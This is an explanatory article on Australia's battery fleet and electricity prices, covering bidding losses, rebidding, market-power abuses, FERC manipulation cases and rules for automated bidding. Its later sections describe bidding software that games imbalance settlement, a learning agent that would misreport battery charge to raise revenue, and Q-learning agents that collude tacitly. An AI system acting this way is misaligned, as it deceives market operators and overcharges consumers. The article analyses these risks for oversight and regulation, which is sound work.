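As Australia's battery fleet grew, the early-evening price peak fell from nearly $500 per MWh in the last quarter of 2024 to about $100 a year later, according to NewsBase's *Australia's giant battery fleet has killed the evening price spike*, which uses AEMO data. Batteries charge around midday, when solar power is cheap, and undercut gas plants in the evening.

| Quarter | Average price, compared with a year earlier | Average battery discharge | Share of evening-peak prices set by batteries |
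|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | down 44% | 268 MW | nearly 40% |
| January–March 2026 | down 12% | 359 MW | 36% |
| April–June 2026 | down 47% | 476 MW | 46% |

The price and discharge figures come from AEMO's *Renewables supply more than half of quarterly energy supply* (2026) and *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026), and from Galloway's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report*, which presents AEMO's results for the second quarter of 2026. The evening shares for the first and last quarters come from NewsBase and Energy-Storage.news' *One market into many*, both of which also use AEMO's data.

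Batteries reduced their own profits by narrowing the gap between their buying and selling prices. Galloway reports that in the second quarter of 2026 they discharged almost three times as much as a year earlier, but the gap shrank by 85 per cent to $51 and their net revenue fell by 56 per cent. Hirth's simulation of electric cars relied on the same feedback.

Other changes explain part of the fall in prices. In the last quarter of 2025, wind output was 29 per cent higher than a year before and output from large solar farms was 15 per cent higher. The half-hourly price also exceeded $5,000 only three times in that quarter, compared with 23 times a year earlier, according to the AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 per MWh October to December 2025* (2026). One half-hour at $15,000 in a single region adds about $33 to the five-region average for that time of day over a quarter, so those 23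 could account for a good part of the $500 peak. Batteries may have prevented some such spikes in 2025, but these figures cannot show how many.

More price-setting by batteries is not always a benefit. On 5 February 2026, the New South Wales price reached the cap in the afternoon and spiked again several times before evening. AEMO found that discharging batteries set the price in most of those intervals.

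### Charging at $14,000 per MWh

At 1.25 pm on 20 November 2025, and again at 9.10 the next morning, the New South Wales price jumped to about $14,000 for a single interval. Modo Energy's *Constrained charging* (2025) found that five batteries were charging during one of the spikes, which cost them $600 to $1,100 per MW. Charging at full power for five minutes at that price costs about $1,170 per MW, so the batteries that lost the most were probably charging at close to full power throughout. The losses were about a fifth of what the batteries had earned that month.

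Modo Energy attributes both events to network constraints combined with a steep rise in demand. A third spike, on 25 November, shows in detail how this can happen, because WattClarity's *One example of why some batteries were charging during price spikes* reconstructs it for the 100 MW Capital battery:

1. Clouds moved over Sydney around noon and rooftop solar output fell. Demand on the grid was soon about 1,500 MW higher than an hour earlier.
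2. A line between Canberra and Lower Tumut was out of service, which limited the flow of power from the south. AEMO's safety limit for the remaining lines adjusts automatically to measured flows, and it probably tightened by a couple of hundred megawatts.
3. Wind and solar farms behind the limit had to reduce their output, and the regional price rose to $14,974.54.
4. At Capital's location, extra consumption relieved the overloaded lines. The dispatch engine therefore calculated a local price of −$39.74 there.
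5. Capital had bid to charge 48 MW at −$20 or less and another 48 MW at $0 or less. The local price was below both, so the engine instructed it to charge at 96 MW.

The engine compares bids with the local price, but batteries pay the regional price. Capital had offered to charge only at a price of zero or below, yet it paid almost $15,000 per MWh.

Dan Lee, who wrote the case study, attributes the episode mainly to how the dispatch engine reacts to sudden changes in the grid. The forecasts support this reading. When AGL, another company, rebid a coal plant at 12.13 pm, it noted that AEMO had forecast a price of −$23.50 for the half-hour ending at 12.30. Charging was the right plan at that price. No bid could have made the engine charge Capital only if the regional price was low.

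However, the software had increased the battery's exposure by moving 48 MW of its charging bid for the 12.15 interval from −$198 to $0. At −$198, the engine would probably not have charged that half of the battery. The line had been out of service since 17 November, and similar spikes had hit five batteries the week before. If postponing the charge costs $50 per MWh, a 1-in-300 chance of paying $15,000 per MWh is enough to justify waiting. The network constraint explains why the loss happened in that interval, but the owner and the software had bid in a way that left the battery exposed to it.

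The software corrected the bid for the next interval by withdrawing all the charging power, and the battery's target was zero when the price reached $20,300. Later that day, by 3.45 pm, the price had fallen to −$719.65, and a meaningful share of the state's batteries appeared to be discharging, which meant paying to supply power. Lee (2025), in *Record intra-day price spread*, notes that AEMO had forecast another spike for the afternoon, but it had not arrived by then.

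A battery can also end up charging at the price cap without a network constraint. Two South Australian batteries, Templers and Lake Bonney, did so on 21 June 2026 and lost an estimated $35,410 and $14,160. Sahand Karimi, whose company OptiGrid sells bidding software, gives two possible explanations in Energy-Storage.news' *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time*. Software preparing for a later spike may bid to charge at almost any price, so if the spike comes early, the battery buys at the spike price. The battery may also still be reducing its charging from the previous interval's target when the price jumps. Karimi does not say which explanation applies to these two batteries.

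### How a whole fleet runs out of charge

On 26 January 2026, temperatures in parts of Adelaide passed 44°C, the wind was weak, and network limits restricted imports from Victoria. AEMO counted 28 intervals with prices above $19,000 between 7 and 9.30 pm. South Australia's batteries were about 90 per cent full when prices rose, according to Energy-Storage.news' *South Australia battery storage captures 4-hour AU$1,000/MWh price event* (2026). The AER reports that they offered 839 MW on average at the start, but less than 100 MW by 8.55 pm. Their owners mostly gave low charge as the reason for withdrawing. Gas plants set the price for the rest of the event.

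Even with perfect timing, the batteries held too little energy to cover the whole evening. Modo Energy puts the fleet's power at 921 MW, and O'Neil estimates that the fleet could run at full power for just under an hour and a half. At 90 per cent charge, it held roughly 1,200 MWh, enough to supply 300 MW throughout the four hours when prices exceeded $1,000. Demand that evening was about 1,200 MW higher than in the previous week.

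AEMO had forecast the January prices a day ahead, but it did not forecast those of 21 June. That Sunday was cold and almost windless, and many batteries sold energy early that evening at $300 to $500. By the time extreme prices began at 7.35 pm, the batteries at Mannum, Torrens Island, Hornsdale, Lake Bonney and Templers had between 4.5 and 24.6 per cent of their charge left, according to Energy-Storage.news' *South Australia hits AU$20,300/MWh price cap twice in one evening*. RenewEconomy reports that around half the state's batteries could sell in the first extreme interval and far fewer in the later ones. There was too little wind overnight to recharge them cheaply. The next morning the price averaged $20,300 for half an hour, and by 8.05 am the batteries were offering nothing.

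O'Neil's reconstruction of the evening of 30 July 2024 shows how one set of forecasts can mislead a whole fleet. A line outage had nearly cut South Australia off from cheap imports, and AEMO expected the outage to end by 7 pm.

| Time | Price and AEMO's forecast | Charge left in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 pm | high prices within the hour, easing around 7 pm | almost full |
| 6.05 pm | $1,040, with more prices above $1,000 to come | about 75% |
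| 6.40 pm | $361, with no further spikes | about 50% |
| 7.05 pm | about $300, but the line is still out | about 40% |
| 7.15 pm | $12,500, staying at or above that level | just over a third |

Between the two periods of extreme prices, the fleet sold nearly 160 MWh for about $82,000, an average of $520 per MWh. O'Neil calculates that the same energy could have earned up to $2.4 million after 7.15 pm. This is an upper limit, because offering another 160 MWh then would have lowered the price. The Torrens Island battery made up about 60 per cent of the fleet, so it accounted for much of the fleet's behaviour.

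The forecasts showed the outage throughout, and by 6.40 pm they showed it running late. The forecast price stayed low because AEMO calculates it from existing bids, and generators had not yet raised theirs. An optimiser that assigned even a 4 per cent chance to prices returning to $15,000 would have held the battery's charge instead of selling at $520.

Similar batteries also run out at similar times. Suppose a region needs 300 MW for four hours from ten 60 MW batteries. Five hold 90 MWh each and five hold 60 MWh each. Each supplies 30 MW, so the five that held 60 MWh are empty after two hours. The others then have to double their output to 60 MW each, which uses up the 30 MWh each has left in half an hour, and the region is short of power for the remaining hour and a half. The AER describes a "cascading reduction in the state of charge" on 21 and 22 June.

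Better bidding could not close this gap, because the ten batteries hold 750 MWh and the region needs 1,200. If they all waited to discharge, the shortage would come earlier. O'Neil makes this point about the January evening. Karimi makes it about the June evening, when more cautious bidding might have led to much higher prices earlier and less extreme prices later. Running out early was therefore expensive for the owners, but not necessarily for consumers.

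An owner does best by having energy left when the others have none. The Mannum battery earned an estimated $151,740 on 21 June with an average output of only 15 MW. That advantage gives owners a reason to choose different strategies, which would spread out the fleet's response. But OptiGrid's data show that South Australia's batteries generally held more charge in reserve over the next two days, so the fleet again moved in one direction in response to that evening.

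### Does rebidding spoil the forecasts?

The number of rebids has grown considerably over five years, according to the Nelson review, an expert review of the market that Kelly discusses. Kelly also cites research by Abhijith Prakash, Anna Bruce and Iain MacGill, which found that solar and wind farms, batteries and demand response together submitted more than 40 per cent of rebids in 2021. The Nelson review recommended that regulators make sure rebidding and algorithmic bidding "do not distort forecasting and price discovery".

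AEMO builds its forecasts from current bids, and bidding software changes those bids in response to the forecasts. On 26 January, AEMO's price forecast for 7.25 pm fell from $14,499 to $3,300 between one update and the next. At 7.18 pm Vena Energy withdrew 40 MW of cheap power from its Tailem Bend battery, citing this change. The AER found that the withdrawal contributed to the high price at 8.15 pm. If many bidders react like this, forecasts could swing for much the same reason as a delayed imbalance price, though this one case does not show that they do.

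Kelly answers that batteries need to rebid more often than other plants because their energy is limited. The amount a battery can offer at 8.15 depends on how much it has to discharge before then, which nobody knows an hour in advance. A gas plant with enough fuel can leave its offer unchanged. Rebidding also stopped Capital's losses after five minutes.

The number of rebids is a poor measure of the harm they do to forecasts. Mannum's 13 rebids on 27 January lowered its offer for 8.15 am step by step, so each new forecast was a little closer to what the battery could deliver. At 7.12 am, the Hornsdale battery moved 59 MW to prices below $1,000 for the same interval, then withdrew most of it at 8.02 and 8.07 because it was nearly empty. For about 50 minutes, AEMO's forecasts included cheap power that the battery would not be able to supply.

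The AER's investigations give only limited support to the critics. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that rebids had contributed to 14 of the 55 extreme prices it examined, and concluded that rebidding was not a primary cause. Firms made some of those rebids for commercial reasons, including to earn a higher price. But the AER looked for cheap power that firms had withdrawn before a spike. It did not test whether frequent rebidding makes forecasts less accurate on ordinary days, which would require comparing forecast errors with rebidding over many months.

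Kelly sees no compelling case yet for tighter or looser rules. A simple limit on the number of rebids would be risky, because a battery that had reached the limit could not withdraw an offer after running out of charge, and AEMO would be counting on power that did not exist.

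## How a single bidder can manipulate the price, and the rules against it

A seller can raise the electricity price without lying or making a deal with a competitor. Suppose two sellers each have 100 MW that costs $40 per MWh to produce, demand is 150 MW, and the price cap is $300. The first seller offers everything at $40. If the second does the same, the price is $40 and neither makes a profit. If the second offers at $300 instead, buyers still need 50 MW from it, so the price rises to $300 and the second seller earns 50 × (300 − 40) = $13,000 an hour. No other offer would earn it more. The first seller earns $26,000 an hour because it sells its full 100 MW at the same price.

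The second seller has market power, meaning it can profitably move the market price on its own. It would lose this power if demand fell to 100 MW, because the first seller could then supply everyone. Market power therefore tends to last for short periods, such as a hot evening or an hour when a failed line cuts a region off from its neighbours.

Exercising market power is often lawful. RenewEconomy's *Charge, Discharge, Dominate*, a commentary on Australian batteries, notes that firms in Australia may do so as long as they do not collude. High prices encourage investors to build new plants, but that can take years, and consumers pay the high prices in the meantime.

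Manipulation usually involves a false statement or an action meant to distort the market. The second seller would be manipulating the market if it offered only 50 MW and blamed a fault that did not exist. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, defines fraud more broadly, as any action "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market". The law firm Bracewell warns in *FERC Issues Settlement Order Reaffirming "Gaming" Prohibition in Power Markets* that this definition can cover a firm that merely takes advantage of a flaw in the market's design.

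### Moving the imbalance price in a single minute

European firms settle their imbalances by the quarter-hour, but the reserves a grid operator activates in one minute can determine the price for the whole quarter-hour. In *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025) tested whether a battery could exploit this.

They modelled a 10 MW battery that stores 20 MWh, using Belgian and Dutch data from 2023. The owner decides in advance how much energy the battery will supply or absorb over the quarter-hour. An optimiser then chooses its power in each minute to maximise

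revenue = imbalance price × net energy supplied

The net energy is fixed, so the optimiser can earn more only by changing the price. It can calculate how because the model also includes the system operator, which activates the cheapest reserves that cover the imbalance. The researchers compared the result with a battery that spreads the same energy evenly over the quarter-hour.

Between 8.30 and 8.45 pm on 25 March 2023, Belgium had a small surplus, and the battery's task was to charge at 2.6 MW on average. The operator's need for downward reserve, which removes surplus power, peaked in minute 7, when the optimiser discharged the battery at full power and increased the surplus. The operator then had to use more extreme reserve bids, and the price for the whole quarter-hour fell from −€85 to −€351 per MWh. Firms earn money by consuming when the price is negative, so the battery earned more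 on all the energy it absorbed. To keep its average at 2.6 MW, it only had to charge at about 3.5 MW on average in the other 14 minutes.

Karimi Madahi and colleagues put the gain at €693, but that seems to be the figure for a full hour. Charging at 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour uses 0.65 MWh, and 0.65 × (351 − 85) is about €173. The euro figures for their other examples don't have this problem.

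On 2 May, charging at a steady 8.9 MW would have turned a Belgian surplus into a shortage and cost the battery €305. The optimiser instead discharged the battery during the first minute, which triggered a manual reserve that stayed active until the end of the quarter-hour. This kept the price negative, and the battery earned €195.

The Dutch examples involve the rule that applies two prices when TenneT activates reserves in both directions. On 26 January, charging evenly would have triggered the rule and exposed the battery to a €133.50 price. The optimiser avoided this by pausing whenever the grid was close to balance, which helped the operator. But it also discharged in minute 6, during a surplus, to push the price down to −€255. Together these moves improved the result by €550.

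On 17 January, the battery supplied 9 MW on average and made the imbalance worse in almost every minute, yet it received the high price meant for shortages. A battery can be paid this price for adding to a surplus because, when TenneT activates reserves in both directions, the price also depends on whether the balance of upward and downward reserves keeps rising, not only on whether the grid has too much or too little power.

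The study shows that these strategies are possible, but not how often they would be profitable. The four quarter-hours are selected examples, and the optimiser knew every imbalance and reserve bid in advance. A real bidder gets its data minutes late and has to guess which minute will set the price. The current Belgian formula would probably also remove the gain in both Belgian examples, because it keeps the price neutral while the average imbalance is within 25 MW of zero. But a bidder may lose little money on a wrong guess, and so could try often, because one minute at 10 MW moves only 0.17 MWh and the battery recovers most of it in the remaining minutes.

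Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling imbalances every five minutes. One minute in the wrong direction would then be a fifth of the period instead of a fifteenth, and would cut more from the energy the battery is paid for. They also suggest adjusting each firm's payment based on the number of minutes it helped the grid, but they tested neither change.

### Withholding a battery's energy

In Australia, a battery owner can raise the price by moving power from a low price band to a higher one shortly before delivery. The owner can also empty the battery early, so it has nothing left to sell when supply is tight.

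Emptying a battery early is most profitable for a firm that owns other plants. Suppose a firm owns a 400 MW gas plant and a 100 MW battery that holds one hour of energy. At 7 pm the price will be $300 per MWh if the battery can still discharge and $10,000 if it is empty. The firm sells the battery's energy at 6 pm for $300, so it loses nothing on the battery. The gas plant earns 400 × (10,000 − 300) = $3.88 million more from 7 to 8 pm. A firm that owned only the battery would gain nothing from the spike.

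The RenewEconomy commentary describes both methods and tries to measure how common they are. It uses AER reports on five-minute prices above $5,000 per MWh, which list the "significant rebids" that contributed to each one. In the second half of 2024, batteries were involved in nearly as many of these intervals as any other technology, although they made up less than 3 per cent of the market's capacity. The most active batteries were in South Australia, where weak connections to other regions make market power easier to use.

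The commentary concludes that generators with many significant rebids are almost certainly exercising market power, because $5,000 is far above any generator's running cost. But a battery's stored energy can be worth $5,000 per MWh, for example when there is a one-in-three chance of a $15,000 price later in the evening. An owner without market power should then refuse to sell it for less. A battery may also withdraw power because it is nearly empty, as many did in January 2026. The number of rebids does not distinguish these cases from deliberate withholding. A low charge does not rule out withholding either, since the owner may have emptied the battery early on purpose.

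Fluence adds that most battery rebids include updates, required by the market rules, on how much power the battery can deliver in later intervals. The timing of rebids may matter more than their number. The Australian Financial Markets Association, whose members include electricity traders, reports in its submission *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that some members worry that frequent late rebids by certain battery operators could cause the market's results to diverge from efficient price signals.

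Competition has increased since the period the commentary covers. According to the AER, installed battery capacity rose from 2.2 to 6.1 GW during 2025, which strengthened competition in the evening, although pressures remain at certain times and in some regions. More batteries reduce each owner's market power on most evenings, but they help less when most of them are empty, because the few sellers with energy left face little competition.

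### Selling a reduction that never happened

A consumer who reduces demand receives payment for electricity not used, which no meter can measure. The operator has to estimate a baseline, the amount the consumer would otherwise have used:

payment = (baseline − actual use) × price

Suppose a factory normally uses 10 MW and cuts its use to 9 MW. It should be paid for a reduction of 1 MW, but if it gets the operator to accept a baseline of 14 MW, it is paid for 5 MW.

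FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, did this on a large scale. The mill used about 95 MW and usually generated nearly all of it on site. In July 2007, during the five days that set its baseline, it reduced its own generation by 30 to 40 MW and bought the missing power from the grid for an extra $120,000. It then returned to normal operation and offered the grid operator a daily reduction of 20 MW.

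Under the program's rules, the operator did not update the baseline on days when it accepted an offer. Rumford kept its false baseline in place by offering at the minimum price, so that the operator accepted nearly every offer. Over six months, consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened. Rumford received 85 per cent of this, and two intermediaries shared the rest.

An energy consultant proposed the plan. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate, accepted the consultant's assurances and let the consultant's firm manage the daily offers. FERC accused another mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, of the same scheme. FERC assessed penalties of $5 million against Lincoln, $7.5 million against the consulting firm and $1.25 million against the consultant, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand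 Response Cases* (2013).

OhmConnect, which pools demand reductions from many individual customers, overstated what it could deliver. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023), most of its bids in California in the first half of 2018 exceeded the total metered load of the customers behind them, so it could not have fulfilled those bids even if every customer had switched everything off.

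### Two batteries in California

Terra-Gen owned two batteries beside wind farms in California. The state's grid operator, CAISO, paid Terra-Gen to keep them ready to charge on command, a service that helps keep the grid's frequency stable. FERC's staff found that between 2020 and 2022, when high prices made charging expensive, Terra-Gen disconnected the batteries from CAISO's automatic control or reported outages without a legitimate basis. Terra-Gen had to pay for not following CAISO's commands, but this cost less than charging the batteries would have.

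People devised the strategy. McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators' Failure to Provide Value* (2026) quotes a vice president's email saying "we will leave the market" if CAISO told the battery to charge during a period of high prices.

The Vista case concerned forecasts of how much energy a battery would hold at midnight. Vista could make one each morning for its 40 MW battery, which stored up to 40 MWh. On 33 days in the summer of 2022, it forecast 4 MWh or less, so CAISO expected a nearly empty battery and paid Vista to be ready to charge it at 40 MW. But Vista had also agreed to be ready to discharge in the last hour before midnight, and CAISO's software kept about 20 MWh in the battery for this. To make room for charging, the software then had to discharge the battery, and CAISO often paid Vista more than the market price for that energy. According to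 FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Vista received $1.485 million for these discharges and $185,000 for being ready to charge.

| Firm | Repaid | Penalty | Time from end of conduct to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2.84 million | $10 million agreed, $200,000 payable | 5 years |
| OhmConnect | $8,906 | $141,094 | 5 years |
| Vista | $1.67 million | $1 million | 2 years |
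| Terra-Gen | $681,007 | $4.95 million | 4 years |

Rumford was bankrupt by the time it settled, so FERC accepted $3.04 million in total. Terra-Gen's penalty also covers misleading statements to investigators. The figures for Terra-Gen come from FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions*.

A penalty deters a firm only if it outweighs the chance of not getting caught. If a firm gains G, and regulators catch it with probability q and make it repay G plus a penalty P, its expected profit is

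G − q × (G + P)

This is positive when q is below about 63 per cent (1.67 / 2.67) using Vista's figures, but only when q is below about 12 per cent using Terra-Gen's. The calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to a firm's reputation, but it suggests a penalty smaller than the gain is a weak deterrent.

In April 2026 FERC assessed a much larger penalty, $722 million, against American Efficient and related companies for taking payments for an energy efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. The case is still pending. All the other penalties that FERC counts since 2007 total $916 million.

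### When software finds the strategy

People devised the strategies at Rumford and Terra-Gen. The OhmConnect and Vista settlements did not depend on whether a person or a program chose the numbers, because the standard for bids in California's market rules is what the firm knew or should have known.

Software could do so. Karimi Madahi and colleagues gave their optimiser a goal and a model of how reserves set the price, but did not tell it to make the Belgian surplus worse. It calculated from these that it should discharge in minute 7. An optimiser that treats the price as fixed would never make this move, because it would calculate no gain from it.

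An auditor could therefore check whether a bidder's model includes the bidder's own effect on the price. Finding that it does would not prove bad intent, because a battery owner who ignores this effect may supply too much power during a small shortage and help cause an overshoot.

A learning agent is harder to inspect because it doesn't need an explicit model of the price. If a few discharges at the wrong moment happen to increase its reward, it makes them more often. The Vista case shows how easily this could produce a false statement. If software can choose the midnight forecast and its reward is revenue, it will tend to report an empty battery whenever that increases revenue, even though nobody decided to mislead the operator. The developer can prevent this by calculating the forecast from the battery's actual schedule instead of letting the agent choose it, but must recognize the opportunity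 before the agent learns to exploit it.

Rules based on purpose work poorly in such cases. FERC's investigators had emails from Terra-Gen that explained the plan, but the company admitted only to breaking the market's rules and neither admitted nor denied manipulation. With software, investigators would have to rely on its settings, its test results and what the staff did when they saw where the profit came from. If staff learn that a battery earns money by making imbalances worse, leaving the software running is a human decision. Purpose is harder to show if the staff never checked where the profit came from.

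The "should have known" test applies to that firm too. Vista knew, or should have known, that its battery would hold about 20 MWh at midnight, and FERC did not need to show why Vista had forecast 4 MWh. The test works well when a bid contains information that the operator can check later. It is less useful against the imbalance strategy, in which the battery submits no false information.

A rule could instead prohibit any action that worsens an imbalance, whatever the reason. But a battery responding to a price that is two minutes old may also discharge into a surplus, with no intent to manipulate, and its meter readings could look just like a manipulator's. Punishing both would discourage passive balancing. Changing the settlement so that manipulation is no longer profitable avoids the question of intent, but this is possible only after someone has found the flaw.

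### Price caps and automatic bid replacement

A price cap limits how much a seller can gain from market power but does not remove the incentive to use it. In the example with two sellers, lowering the cap from $300 to $100 cuts the second seller's profit from $13,000 to $3,000 an hour, but offering at the cap is still its best choice.

Australia combines a high price cap with a limit on how long extreme prices can last. The operator adds up the five-minute prices of the past seven days, and a much lower cap applies once the total passes a cumulative threshold. According to Ashurst's *Australian electricity and gas markets* (2026), the cap rose from $20,300 to $23,200 per MWh in July 2026, and the threshold rose from $1,823,600 to $2,225,900. At the new values, prices would have to stay at the cap for about eight hours to reach the threshold. The threshold protects consumers from a long crisis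 but hardly affects prices on a single evening. The 28 extreme prices in South Australia on 26 January 2026 added up to less than a third of it.

The lower cap, which is meant to stop sellers from withholding power, can make them withhold it if it is set below their costs. In June 2022 the cap was $300, below the fuel cost of many plants. Generators withdrew their offers, and AEMO suspended the whole market for more than a week.

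Before the price is set, software in some US markets tests whether the market could meet demand without a particular seller or group of sellers. If it couldn't, the software replaces their high offers with lower ones. In the example, demand is 150 MW and the first seller has only 100 MW, so the second seller fails the test. If the rule allows cost plus 10 per cent, the software changes the $300 offer to $44, which becomes the price. The test works equally well for a human trader, an optimiser and a learning agent, because it doesn't depend on why the offer was high.

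In October 2021, FERC allowed CAISO to apply this kind of control to batteries (Villanueva and Thompson, 2021, *FERC Accepts CAISO Proposal Regarding Storage and Demand Response Resources*). Estimating a battery's cost is the hard part. If the operator's software leaves out the chance of a later price spike, the battery may have to sell early and be empty when the spike comes. The operator therefore needs a good price forecast of its own.

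The control also checks only the price of an offer. Vista submitted its false forecasts in the summer after FERC approved the control. CAISO closed that loophole by changing the payment rule in September 2022, almost two years before the settlement in which FERC punished its use. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves CAISO Energy Storage Bid Cost Recovery Changes* (2025) reports that CAISO later had to revise its payments to batteries again to limit gaming.

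### Bans on misleading rebids

Australia has no automatic replacement of high offers and relies more on rules about honest bidding. Its rules once required firms to bid in good faith, so the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) had to prove what traders had been thinking. In 2011 the Federal Court dismissed the AER's case against Stanwell, a Queensland generator, over several rebids in 2008. Since July 2016 the rules have instead prohibited false or misleading bids. A firm breaks them if it does not genuinely intend to honour a bid or has no reasonable basis for making it. The reasonable-basis test suits software better because an investigator can compare the bid with the data the program had at the time.

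The ban has a gap because a truthful rebid can still use market power. When Vena Energy withdrew 40 MW from its Tailem Bend battery in January 2026, it correctly cited a change in AEMO's forecast. Such a reason explains what triggered the rebid, but not whether the owner expected to profit from a higher price at another plant.

The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocacy group, makes this argument in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), saying that the regulator cannot tell legitimate from illegitimate rebids because the rules lead it to examine bids one at a time. The group wants the regulator to have the power to consider everything a firm owns and how concentrated the market is. In the example of the gas plant and the battery, only that approach would reveal the motive for selling at 6 pm. Some members of the financial markets association have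 the more basic complaint that the reasons generated by certain bidding programs contain too little detail to explain a rebid's purpose.

### Rules for the software itself

In March 2026 the AER proposed new guidance on automated bidding and AI. Firms would have had to say when software had made a rebid. The AER also suggested that firms have their models tested and certified, keep records, and be able to suspend or change any model at any time. Suppliers of bidding software could be liable for breaches of the market rules.

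Almost everyone opposed some part of the proposals. Fluence expected firms to label every bid as automated, since they all use software and their traders often adjust its settings. The battery owner Neoen, in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), objected to certification and worried most about the duty to be able to suspend a model, because it considers the software essential to running its plants. The financial markets association compared punishing software suppliers to prosecuting car manufacturers instead of getaway drivers. The Justice and Equity Centre, which wants stricter regulation, thought the proposed duties were too vague to enforce and might create a false impression that someone was managing the problem.

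Neoen's objection is weaker than it looks, because a firm that cannot stop a faulty bidding program without losing control of its battery needs a simpler backup whatever the regulator decides. The criticism that the duties are vague is harder to answer, because a requirement to test a model achieves little unless it specifies what to test for.

The AER then postponed the revision because the timetable for a related market reform had changed. In August, after five months of consultation and review, it instead published its non-binding guidance on automated bidding, which clarified its expectations but added no new duties. Under the guidance, firms remain responsible for every automated bid and should check their suppliers before and after signing a contract. The AER considers a system riskier if its bids go straight to AEMO and the firm cannot check or change them. Automatic logs can serve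 as the required record if they capture the inputs, the decision logic and the resulting bid. The AER kept its view that suppliers may be liable, but left out the proposed certification.

In 2024 the EU amended REMIT, its regulation against abuse of wholesale energy markets, to cover algorithmic trading. Firms must notify regulators that they trade by algorithm, keep records, set trading limits and have controls that prevent faulty orders. These duties can stop a program from mistakenly buying 1,000 MW instead of 10, and the records help investigators reconstruct what happened. The duties are less likely to stop a manipulative strategy that works as the program calculated, because nothing has malfunctioned.

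REMIT defines algorithmic trading in terms of orders, and a battery that worsens an imbalance for one minute does not submit any. The software behind the strategy that Karimi Madahi and colleagues found may therefore fall outside the duties on algorithmic trading. The general ban on manipulation is broader. It also covers other behaviour that pushes the price of a wholesale energy product to an artificial level, and regulators do not have to prove intent when the manipulation was completed. They would still have to show that the price was artificial, even though the operator had calculated it correctly under its own published formula.

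## Whether learning bidders collude without being told to

In the earlier example of market power, two sellers each had 100 MW and a cost of $40 per MWh, and the price cap was $300. If demand is 90 MW instead of 150, neither can raise the price alone. When they compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches $40 and neither makes a profit.

Both would do better by offering at $300. If they share the demand equally, each sells 45 MW and earns 45 × (300 − 40) = $11,700 an hour. A seller that cuts its offer to $299 supplies all 90 MW and earns 90 × (299 − 40) = $23,310 that hour. But if its rival offers at cost in every later hour, the seller earns nothing more.

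Tacit collusion means that competitors sustain prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Let δ be what a dollar of profit in the next hour is worth now. Staying at $300 pays at least as well as undercutting if

11,700 / (1 − δ) ≥ 23,310

This holds when δ is at least 0.498, meaning next hour's profit must be worth at least about half as much as this hour's. The threshold is roughly 1 − 1/n with n sellers, or 0.9 for ten. Money loses almost no value in an hour, so impatience will rarely break up the arrangement. The punishment also doesn't have to last forever, because undercutting gains $11,610 once and a single hour at $40 costs $11,700.

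The practical problems are harder. The sellers have to settle on the same high price without communicating, notice when someone undercuts it, and return to it after a price war.

### The experiment behind the concern

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning agents could solve these problems by trial and error. Two simulated firms sold similar products and chose among 15 prices in each period. Each agent knew only the two prices from the period before, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for every price in every situation. After each period, an agent updates the score of the price it has just tried:

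new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The last term makes the agent consider the later effects of a price, such as a price war. The agents began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest score.

The agents' profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. The researchers then forced one agent to undercut for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and in most cases both were back at the old price after five to seven periods. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. Agents with no memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits. In the main experiment, profits were 85 per cent of the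 way to the monopoly level with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

With mid-range settings, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years of five-minute electricity auctions. A firm could train its agent in a simulator instead, but the agent would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals.

### When high prices come from poor learning

High prices can also persist because the agents never discover that undercutting pays. Suppose two agents happen to try high prices at the same time, record good profits, and stop experimenting before either has properly tested a lower price. Prices then stay high even though neither agent would punish the other for undercutting.

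*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) shows that even agents with no memory can appear to collude if they reduce their experimentation too quickly. In its simulations, Q-learning agents that experimented more cooperated less, and the apparent collusion disappeared with more sophisticated algorithms. One of these algorithms also consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a firm would have a good reason to abandon Q-learning.

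Poor learning does not fully explain the original result. Calvano and colleagues checked whether each agent could have earned more against its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, neither agent could have, and on average the agents earned only 0.2 per cent less than the most they could have.

Even high prices that agents reach by mistake could last a long time. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning agents without memory should eventually reach competitive prices if they experiment enough, but that the time this takes grows extremely fast as the agents give more weight to future profit.

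*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites research by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which agents that had learned to collude set competitive prices when they faced opponents they had not trained with. It also notes that researchers often judge agents only by their final behaviour, which leaves out any losses made while learning, whereas a firm that learns in a live market loses money on every bad price. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in real pricing software.

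### Learning generators on a congested grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, studied the same question in a simulated electricity market, using a more advanced learning method. Four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW supplied a grid with seven locations, each with its own price. Each agent chose only the slope of its offers. At a slope of zero, it offered all its power at cost. At a slope of 40, a generator with a cost of €20 offered its cheapest power just above €20 and its most expensive at almost €60.

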